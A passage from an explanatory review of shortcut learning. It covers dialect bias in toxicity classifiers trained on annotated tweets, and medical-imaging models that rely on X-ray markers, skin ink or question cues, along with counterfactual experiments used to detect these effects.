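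Sap and colleagues' neural classifier showed the same reversal. Within the Davidson dataset, it wrongly predicted hate less often for AAE tweets than for white-aligned ones (0.8% against 3.8%). On the 2013 tweets, its average probability of hate was higher for AAE tweets than for white-aligned ones (3.2% against 2.2%, calculated by subtracting its other two probabilities from 100%). An audit using only the Davidson dataset would have got the direction of this disparity wrong.

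### Keyword searches, annotators and word use

Keyword searches contributed to the problem. Davidson and colleagues report that AAE is over-represented in the Davidson dataset because people used some keywords associated with its speakers more often than other terms on the list. Such a search finds AAE tweets that contain a listed word and leaves out most ordinary ones, so the training data contains few harmless examples of AAE. Keyword searches can also lead a classifier to treat a word as a sign that a tweet is harmless. This happened with "Charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which Hatebase lists as insults but people mostly use innocently.

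But sampling can't fully explain the gaps. The Founta dataset, which was closer to a random sample, produced some of the largest gaps, while the Golbeck dataset, collected with only ten keywords and phrases, produced one of the smaller ones. These datasets also differ in their labels and annotators, so the comparison is only suggestive. The experiment with dialect information is better evidence that annotators contribute to the gaps, because it changed the ratings without changing the tweets.

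The annotators' backgrounds may also matter, but it is hard to say how much. Of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset, 48% were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all knew English well enough. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but a classifier trained on it still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

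In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined whether annotators' beliefs were associated with such ratings. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of which were harmless AAE posts without swearwords. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or political leaning was significantly associated with finding the posts offensive. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly either, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

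In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, including 270 in AAE, some with swearwords. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The association between annotators' racist beliefs and their ratings of these posts fell just short of significance for offensiveness, and there was none for racism.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites this work as evidence that annotators with racist beliefs more often rate African American English (AAE) as toxic. The work did find this, but the effect was far smaller than for posts hostile to black people. In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate those posts as racist (correlation −0.574). Annotators' beliefs therefore seem to matter much more for missing racism than for mistaking AAE for abuse.

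The weak correlations don't rule out annotator bias. If most annotators misread a phrase in the same way, comparing them with one another will reveal little, even if the labels are badly biased. The studies also did not measure whether annotators knew African American English, and an annotator's race does not show this.

The remaining explanation is that the groups use some words at different rates, and the figures for the n-word and "bitch" show that they do. A higher rate of "offensive" labels for black-aligned tweets may therefore be partly correct if "offensive" means containing a word that many people find rude. But if it means hostile towards someone, the word alone doesn't justify the label, because the same word can be a greeting in one tweet and an attack in another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the true rate of abuse could explain some of their results,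 and that ruling this out would require reliable labels for both abuse and race.

The three explanations are compatible. Searches can bring in AAE tweets that contain particular words, annotators can label too many of those tweets offensive, and a classifier can then associate the words with offensiveness and apply that association to people who use them often. The evidence does not establish how much each contributes.

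### Label bias or shortcut?

Researchers disagree about whether this failure counts as shortcut learning, because the classifier may only be reproducing its annotators' mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AAE tweets, 100 are hostile. Annotators correctly mark those 100 as offensive but also mark 200 harmless ones. A model that copies the annotators perfectly scores 100% accuracy on an internal test that uses their labels, although it wrongly flags 200 of the 900 harmless tweets (22%). A model that recognised hostility perfectly would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the labels on the 200 harmless tweets marked as offensive.

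Biased labels are a different problem from the chest drains. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, the intended rule and the shortcuts all pass the internal test, and training happens to find a shortcut. When the labels are biased enough, the intended rule does worse than the biased one on both the training data and the internal test.

For this reason, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, classify the findings of Sap and colleagues as label bias. They contrast it with selection bias, where the labels may be right but the training data represent some groups poorly. As an example of selection bias, Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language-identification tool classified 13.2% of black-aligned tweets as not English, against 7.6% of white-aligned ones. This disparity can arise without anyone misjudging AAE. Training the tool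 on more AAE could solve it, whereas adding AAE tweets with biased labels would reinforce label bias.

Medical researchers also treat biased labels as a separate problem. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) calls it "annotation disparity", and *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* argues that relabelling the data is the most effective remedy and perhaps the only one. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) add that dialect bias stems from social attitudes, whereas the artefacts in many other language datasets arise during data creation.

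If a model is meant to detect hostility, its reliance on dialect is arguably a shortcut, because dialect is the wrong cue wherever the correlation came from. Geirhos and colleagues take this view of a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from clues such as the names of women's colleges. They link this to shortcut learning, but add that not all unfair algorithmic decisions are linked to it.

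Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious, because context can always change the meaning. Even "amazing" should not by itself determine whether a review is positive, since it may follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this stricter standard, a link between an African American English word and toxicity is spurious even if every annotator agrees with it. But a link between a slur and toxicity is also spurious by this standard, and few moderators would want a classifier to ignore slurs.

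The classifiers also appear to have done more than copy their labels, since a perfect copy would have no false positives when tested against those same labels. The Davidson-trained classifier's false positive rate for "offensive" was 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on white-aligned ones, so it made the annotators' pattern worse. These rates alone don't show whether dialect or individual words were responsible. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that punctuation and other seemingly irrelevant tokens also correlated strongly with toxicity in the Davidson dataset, though annotators are unlikely to have found punctuation itself offensive.

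Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers use the term and found that they object to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, fail on new data, differ from what a human would use, or cause harm. The link between AAE and offensiveness is objectionable because it is irrelevant to the task and causes harm. But it can hold up on new data labelled by similar annotators, and it matches human judgement in the sense that those annotators use the same cue. A researcher who cares mainly about generalisation could therefore reasonably see no shortcut, even if it is obvious to one who cares about relevance. Performance figures can't settle this because, as Jones and Glocker argue, every measure of bias depends on assumptions about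 how the data arose, including ethical ones about which influences a model should preserve.

Under the definition used here, a classifier that relies on dialect to judge hostility has learned a shortcut, and label bias can cause this. To find out whether the labels are wrong, people who know African American English (AAE) have to judge the tweets again. Their judgments don't show whether a classifier relies on dialect, so researchers have to test that by changing a message's dialect while keeping its meaning and seeing whether the score changes.

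## COVID-19 and skin cancer: experiments that alter the image

Researchers can change a single cue more easily in an image than in a sentence. They can paste a different marker into the corner of an X-ray without altering the rest of the image, whereas rewording a message in another dialect may also change its meaning.

Changing only the marker in an image gives stronger evidence of cause than worse performance at another hospital, where the patients and labels may also differ. A trained network normally gives the same score to the same pixels, so if the score changes after the edit, the marker must be the reason.

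An edit may change more of the image than the researcher intended, or the seam around a pasted patch may affect the network's output. Researchers can help rule this out by making equally large edits elsewhere in the image. An edit can show that a cue affects a score, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's overall accuracy depends on that cue.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 detectors from public images. The positive images came from a GitHub repository that gathered them from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 images from GitHub and 112,120 from the NIH. They also assembled a seemingly better one from the Valencia region of Spain,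 with 1,596 positive images from a regional hospital system and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital (the PadChest collection).

In both datasets, an image's source predicted its diagnosis. Every NIH and PadChest image was negative, so all the positive images came from each dataset's other collection. The study's table lists only 76.5% of the GitHub images as positive, but ranking patients by source alone would still give an AUC above 0.999, by the same formula that gave 0.86 for the pneumonia study.

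*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, reports AUCs for two networks, both research models. The network trained on the GitHub and NIH images scored 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the Valencia images. The network trained on the Valencia images scored 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the GitHub and NIH images.

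The researchers write that the first network lost half of its predictive performance. They don't say how they calculated this, but it fits the drop in the network's margin above an AUC of 0.5, the score for guessing. That margin fell by 47%, from 0.492 to 0.26. The Valencia network's margin fell by 60%, from 0.495 to 0.20.

They then tested other explanations for the drop. Nine other network designs, including three built for COVID-19, showed a similar gap. So did simpler models, which counts against the idea that the drop occurred because the network was too complex.

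A more serious possibility was that "positive" meant something different in the two datasets. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from PCR or antibody tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. A model that had correctly learned the visible signs would miss some of the Valencia cases. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

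Relabelling doesn't control for differences in disease severity. A model trained on the striking cases that journals print may miss milder disease without having learned any shortcut. But severity can't easily explain why the Valencia network did badly on the GitHub images, which should have been easier.

### Heatmaps and translated X-rays

To find out which cues the networks might be using, the researchers began with saliency maps, or heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the score. Their method, Expected Gradients, takes a COVID-negative training image as a starting point and blends it gradually into the X-ray under study. Along the way, it measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, then averages the results over many starting images:

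pixel's contribution = average of [(value in the X-ray − value in the starting image) × sensitivity of the score to that pixel]

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.9 in the X-ray and 0.1 in the starting image. If the score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness throughout the blend, the pixel contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, but the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the collections, and annotations such as arrows that appeared only in the images from publications. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

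The researchers also used a method called CycleGAN to train one network to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones and another to do the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which forces the first two to produce more convincing images. An image passed through one of the first two networks and then the other must also come out close to the original, which discourages needless changes.

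The translating networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, and lung opacity is a genuine sign of disease. They also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to the new class, so the translations had changed most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the translations changed many features at once, they could not show which ones mattered.

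### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues edited some cues by hand. They swapped the laterality markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has COVID-19. Zero means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

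| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Odds of COVID-19 before | Odds of COVID-19 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image with the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 22,000 to 1 for | 79 to 1 for |
| Negative image with the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 million to 1 against | About even |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 76,000 to 1 against | 118 to 1 against |

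The marker swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. This shows how much a marker could affect the network's output, although such odds are not realistic estimates of anyone's risk. The network was also using other information, because neither swap reversed the diagnosis. The positive image remained clearly positive, and the negative one ended just below even odds.

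As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker. They calculated each p-value as (r + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than swapping the marker. For the positive image, no random swap lowered the score more than the marker swap did, so the p-value was 1/1,001, or 0.000999. For the negative image, four random swaps raised the score more than the marker swap did, perhaps because they transferred other cues, so the p-value was 5/1,001, or about 0.005.

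The shoulder edit had the same p-value of 0.005 when compared with moving 1,000 random patches to the same corners. This control matters because moving a patient's shoulders makes the X-ray anatomically odd, and a network might react to the oddness.

Because three edited images could be unusual cases, the researchers repeated both kinds of edit on a random sample of X-rays. They again found that the networks relied on markers and shoulder position. Together with the controls, these results are some of the most direct evidence of shortcut learning in medical imaging.

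### Passing an external test for the wrong reason

The markers stopped helping when the networks were tested on the other dataset, but some cues can still help there. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, so a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray could do better on the external test by giving men higher COVID-19 scores. Patient position, apart from the direction of the beam, was also consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets.

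When the researchers retrained their networks to predict sex and projection (the direction of the beam), every AUC was about 0.95 or higher on both internal and external tests. A network can therefore detect the projection at a new hospital, but the projection's link to COVID-19 did not carry over. Front-to-back views made up 58.1% of the positive Valencia images and 4.7% of the negative ones, compared with 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH ones. A network that had learned from the Valencia images to treat this view as a sign of COVID-19 would be misled by the GitHub and NIH images.

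DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on the external test and that shortcuts may account for part of the rest. This is plausible, but they did not measure that part. A network that can learn to predict sex doesn't necessarily use sex to predict COVID-19, and the researchers judged that theirs probably did but did not test this. Their warning that a model can pass an external test for the wrong reason doesn't depend on that judgement.

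### Why cropping failed and cleaner data helped

DeGrave reports that training on only the central 75% of each X-ray, to remove the markers, did not improve external performance. This result is compatible with the marker swap, which tested an already trained network, because a new network trained on cropped images could learn another cue. Possible replacements include the size of the lungs relative to the image, the position of the shoulder blades, and texture or brightness that reveals the source.

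Collecting better data was more effective. The researchers built a third dataset from Valencia, with positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Valencia dataset, yet training on it raised the AUC on the GitHub and NIH images from 0.70 to 0.80 (p = 0.016). The internal score was close to the external one, so without the source as a clue, the network scored much nearer 0.80 than 0.99 internally. Heatmaps for this network concentrated more on the lungs but still highlighted some irrelevant areas.

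*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for cues in the data. Its "detectives" are networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the classes in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of the positive Valencia images. Those three datasets could still contain other cues, such as markers, and the test doesn't show whether any particular classifier used sharpness or contrast.

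Developers can also check a collection before training on it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool that produces statistics on large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review.

### Toddlers as a comparison group for adults

The GitHub and NIH combination was one of several problems with COVID-19 data. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, narrowed these to 415 relevant ones and, after checking how well the papers documented their methods, reviewed 61 in detail. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. The journal version counts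 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*.

Sixteen of the 61 papers used a pneumonia collection as a comparison group, usually without mentioning that all its patients were aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could therefore do very well by distinguishing small children from adults.

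Other papers used what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from existing datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. Researchers who use such data may unknowingly train and test a model on the same images. One paper reported an external test on a dataset that included the model's training data. Of the 61 papers, 47 reported no external test.

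Roberts and colleagues assessed the papers' methods but did not run the models, so their review shows how many researchers created the conditions for a shortcut but not how many models learned one. But they cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. From what remained, a network could still identify an X-ray's source with an AUC between 0.921 and 0.9997, depending on the collection, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

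The review also recommends testing models on X-rays from before the pandemic. Nobody in those images has COVID-19, so every positive result is a false alarm.

### The limits of saliency maps

Both groups want developers to explain their models' predictions. Roberts and colleagues call interpretability, with methods such as saliency maps, a necessary consideration for clinical use, and DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for it. Yet several earlier teams had used heatmaps to check COVID-19 models trained on similar data and had reported no shortcuts. Each team showed one to three images. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the best-known models, checked three. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained that design on their own data, it had the same kind of gap between internal and external scores as the other models.

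Looking at more images would help but wouldn't solve every problem. A heatmap shows where the network found useful information, not what the information was. If the lungs are highlighted, the network may have detected disease or a difference in contrast. Cues such as a patient's sex or the projection are spread across the whole image, so the heatmap has no obvious spot to highlight. DeGrave and colleagues also found that examining heatmaps across a whole dataset was a lot of work, and interpreting them may require medical knowledge. Chapagai and colleagues found that even a sensible-looking heatmap is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct.

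In the COVID-19 study, the heatmaps were most useful for suggesting what to edit. They highlighted the markers and shoulders, and the edits then showed that these affected the score. Without such tests, reassuring heatmaps are weak evidence that a model is safe to use. Calling explainable AI a prerequisite makes more sense if the term includes the edits.

### Ink and scale bars in skin images

Digitally editing an X-ray always risks introducing something artificial. In skin imaging, researchers can instead add the cue to the patient and take another photograph. Winkler and colleagues used this method in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) to test a network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images of skin growths. Doctors often mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before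 surgery, so images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may show ink more often than images of harmless moles.

The researchers photographed 130 spots (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) before and after applying the ink. They then cropped the images to remove the ink. The false alarms in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas detected | False alarms among 107 moles | Specificity | AUC |
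|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 of 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Specificity is the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared. With ink on the skin, the network wrongly flagged more than half of them. The spots were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

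The AUC fell much less than specificity because every spot in the marked set had ink. The ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so it pushed more moles above the cut-off but had less effect on how the spots ranked against each other. In a clinic, where only some spots have ink, a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUC might fall further. The study did not test a mix of marked and unmarked spots.

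The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only removed the ink, the network should have made about as many false alarms on these images as on the unmarked ones, but it made 3 on the cropped images and 17 on the unmarked ones. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the spot fill more of the frame, and either change could have reduced the false alarms. The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma training images. This is reasonable, but the experiment only shows that ink raised the scores.

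The researchers tested a marketed product, which makes their study more relevant to patients than most of the COVID-19 work. But they chose the images and applied the ink themselves, so the study doesn't show how many patients, if any, had unnecessary surgery.

After studying ink, the same group superimposed scale bars on skin images, in a study summarised by Physician's Weekly. Four of the bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless spot. Two of the four also significantly lowered the AUC, in one case to 0.520, which means the network ranked the images little better than chance.

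### Adding disease to real X-rays

Researchers can now use text-guided image generators to change the disease shown in a medical image. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a requested finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray while trying to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. They used it to test whether models treat one disease as a sign of another.

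For each patient, Cooke and colleagues took an X-ray with no reported disease and made six edited versions, each with a different finding added. They gave all seven images to four research models. In every model, adding one finding raised the scores for others. For Ark+, a large model pretrained on chest X-rays, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. For ElixrB, another large model, the scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. The researchers conclude that the models use general signs of sickness as a shortcut for individual diseases.

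The results probably overstate the problem, because the edits often changed more than one thing. When the researchers asked the tool to add edema, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases, and it did so in 35% to 50% of cases for each of the other findings. A model that then gives a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct. Heart size is a less convincing explanation for higher scores on unrelated diseases, but the researchers acknowledge that the tool may also make subtle changes that people can't see. A useful control would be to run an X-ray through the editor without adding a finding, since any change in the scores would then come from the editing process.

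A radiologist and a radiology resident judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but they saw no unedited images, so it is unclear how they would have rated real X-rays.

Cooke and colleagues also used the edited images for training. On the internal tests, the resulting model had an AUC 3% to 19% higher than a model trained only on real NIH images. On the external tests, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings, but larger models trained on data from more hospitals still did better on external data. Edits can also create a new misleading association while removing another. The new model tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, probably because each edited training image had only one finding added.

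### General-purpose models without the image

General-purpose models take text as well as images, so they can use shortcuts in the question. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested several of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by removing or replacing parts of medical exam questions. *Nature Medicine* published a version of it in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures below are from the preprint.

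GPT-5 correctly answered 86.6% of questions from the medical journal *JAMA* with the images and 82.9% without them, so most of those questions are a poor test of whether a model can read an image. The researchers also selected questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seemed impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer.

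A patient's age and symptoms can legitimately make some diagnoses more likely, so a score above 20% without the image does not prove a shortcut. The researchers tested for cues in the options by keeping the question and correct answer but replacing the wrong options with other plausible ones. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
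| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With new wrong options, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to chance. If it had only memorised the correct answers, it should still have chosen them, so the fall suggests that the original wrong options had helped it, perhaps because some were easy to eliminate. But its accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, which shows that the new options also changed how hard the questions were. Changing only the order of the options had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's accuracy without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%. The percentages fit a set of 175 questions, so the difference was only ten questions.

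The test closest to the marker swap replaced the image with one that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to learned associations between images and answers. However, the text still described the original patient, and if it conflicted with the new image, a model that used both properly could also have given the original answer. The test shows that the models often didn't choose the option the new image supported, but it doesn't show that they didn't use the image.

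Newer models have superseded all of these. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports on a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised clinical tools on several medical benchmarks. Higher scores could reflect better medical reasoning, better use of cues in the questions, or both. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) included Gemini 3 Pro but altered the patient's story instead of an image. In five of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while Gemini 3 Pro and two other models kept theirs. The models differ in how they handle misleading text, but neither study shows whether the newer ones still answer image questions without using the image.

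## Experiments that alter the wording, and attempts to remove the dialect effect

A researcher can test a text classifier for a shortcut by writing the same message twice, changing only an identity term or the dialect, and comparing the scores. Sap and colleagues did this on a small scale with Perspective. Unlike audits of ordinary tweets, this method does not require assuming that two groups of writers post equally harmful messages. But it works only if the two versions mean the same thing, which is easier to ensure when changing an identity term than when changing the dialect.

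### Identity terms in template sentences

Early toxicity classifiers from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as their test data, about 9.6%, then roughly 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), compared with about 12% of those containing "white". A network could therefore lower its training error by giving comments that contain "gay" higher toxicity scores.

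To measure the effect, the researchers put 51 identity terms into harmless templates, such as "I am [term]", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. A classifier with the same false positive rate for every term would score zero.

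They also explain why a separate AUC for each term would not reveal the problem. In their hypothetical example, comments contain "short", "tall" or "average", and a classifier gives higher scores to every comment containing "short", toxic or not. The AUC within each group is 0.93, because the classifier still ranks that group's comments well. When the three groups are pooled, some harmless comments containing "short" outrank toxic comments from the other groups, and the AUC falls to 0.79.

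To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. Each term got enough passages to bring the proportion of its examples that were toxic into line with the proportion in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another version of the model with 4,620 random passages. The table shows AUCs averaged over ten training runs.

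| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Harmless examples of the terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed differences in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed differences in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The differences in false positive rate shrank by only 29%. In the control, extra data alone did not help. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, so an internal test would not have shown the original problem or the improvement.

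These were research models, and template sentences are much simpler than most comments. The researchers also chose the terms by hand, so neither the test nor the remedy covers any term they left out. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used a large set of real comments in which crowdworkers had labelled the identities mentioned. Such comments are more natural, but they don't come in matched pairs, so other differences in content can affect the scores.

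### Swearwords or grammar?

A change of dialect can alter grammar, spelling and vocabulary all at once. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which of these matters. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, then ran both on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues rated as very likely to be AAE. In about 6,000 of these tweets, they replaced swearwords with milder words of similar meaning. The table shows how often the classifiers gave each label to these 6,000 tweets.

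| Training dataset | Label | Original tweets | Swearwords replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson | Hate | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | Hate | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Swearwords clearly matter, especially for the Founta classifier's "hate" label, but the reworded tweets made up only about 12% of the 50,000. The replacements would roughly halve the Founta classifier's "hate" labels, from 5.4% to 2.7% of all tweets, but lower the Davidson classifier's "offensive" labels only from 28.5% to 24.6%. These figures probably understate the role of swearwords, since some of the other tweets must have contained swearwords that the researchers did not replace. Still, the proportionally larger drop in "hate" labels is consistent with *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, where two words explained much more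 of the gap in "hate" than of the gap in "offensive".

Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases from four categories of AAE grammar, such as habitual "be" and double negatives. The Davidson classifier labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets in each category as offensive, close to the 28.5% for all the tweets. The researchers conclude that these categories had little effect.

This is weaker evidence than the swearword experiment, because the researchers did not change the grammar of any tweet. All 50,000 tweets were already strongly AAE, so a tweet without one of the listed phrases probably had other features of the dialect. If each feature raised the score by a similar amount, the comparison would show no difference. Harris and colleagues recommend that future work compare each construction with its standard equivalent.

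If grammar or spelling raises the score, "dialect" is an accurate name for the cue, and people who write in AAE can be wrongly flagged even if they never swear. If only swearwords raise it, the cue is vocabulary. Those words would then raise the score of anyone's tweets, and AAE writers would get more false positives because they use some of them more often or more innocently.

Swearing and dialect can't be fully separated, because some swearwords have a grammatical role in AAE. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" works as a pronoun, and replacing it with "him" removes both a swearword and a feature of the dialect. Some of the reworded tweets also suggest that swearing doesn't explain the whole effect. After the researchers replaced the n-word in a friendly tweet to make "Nah you my man bruh", one classifier still labeled it offensive and the other labeled it abusive.

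*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) used statistical controls instead of rewriting to compare six toxicity and sentiment tools on Twitter, YouTube and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were still biased against AAE expressions after the study controlled for grammar, word categories and meaning. For now, "dialect" is best understood as a label for a mixture of cues. Swearwords are an important cue, but probably not the only one.

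### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

One way to remove a cue is to penalise a model for encoding it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training, which uses three networks. An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. The researchers first trained the encoder and classifier in the usual way. They then alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the other two networks to minimise this quantity:

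loss = 0.05 × classification error + 0.95 × distance of the adversary's answer from 0.5

An output of 0.5 means the adversary can't predict the dialect, so training rewards the encoder for hiding it. The table shows how often the resulting research models wrongly labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive.

| Training dataset | AAE tweets tested | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
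| Founta | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 2013 collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | 2013 collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

On the Founta data, about 85% of the false positives remained after adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%, although macro-F1 rose slightly. Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE tweets, so the table does not show how much of the gap between dialects remained. They also assumed that all the tweets from the 2013 collection were harmless, so some of those counted as false positives may have been flagged correctly.

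With the Davidson data, the false positive rate rose and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.7%. The researchers suggest that the test was too small to be informative, because annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the model did not improve on the 20,000 tweets from 2013 either. More likely, the training data contained too few harmless AAE tweets for the model to learn from.

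The method did not fully hide the dialect in either case. The adversary became only somewhat worse at recognising AAE, and further training to remove more dialect information sharply reduced the accuracy of hate-speech detection.

### When the labels carry the cue

Dixon and colleagues could add harmless sentences about gay people because they had a source of text that was almost certainly harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. But the labels on text in African American English (AAE) may be wrong, which undermines methods that try to correct the model afterwards.

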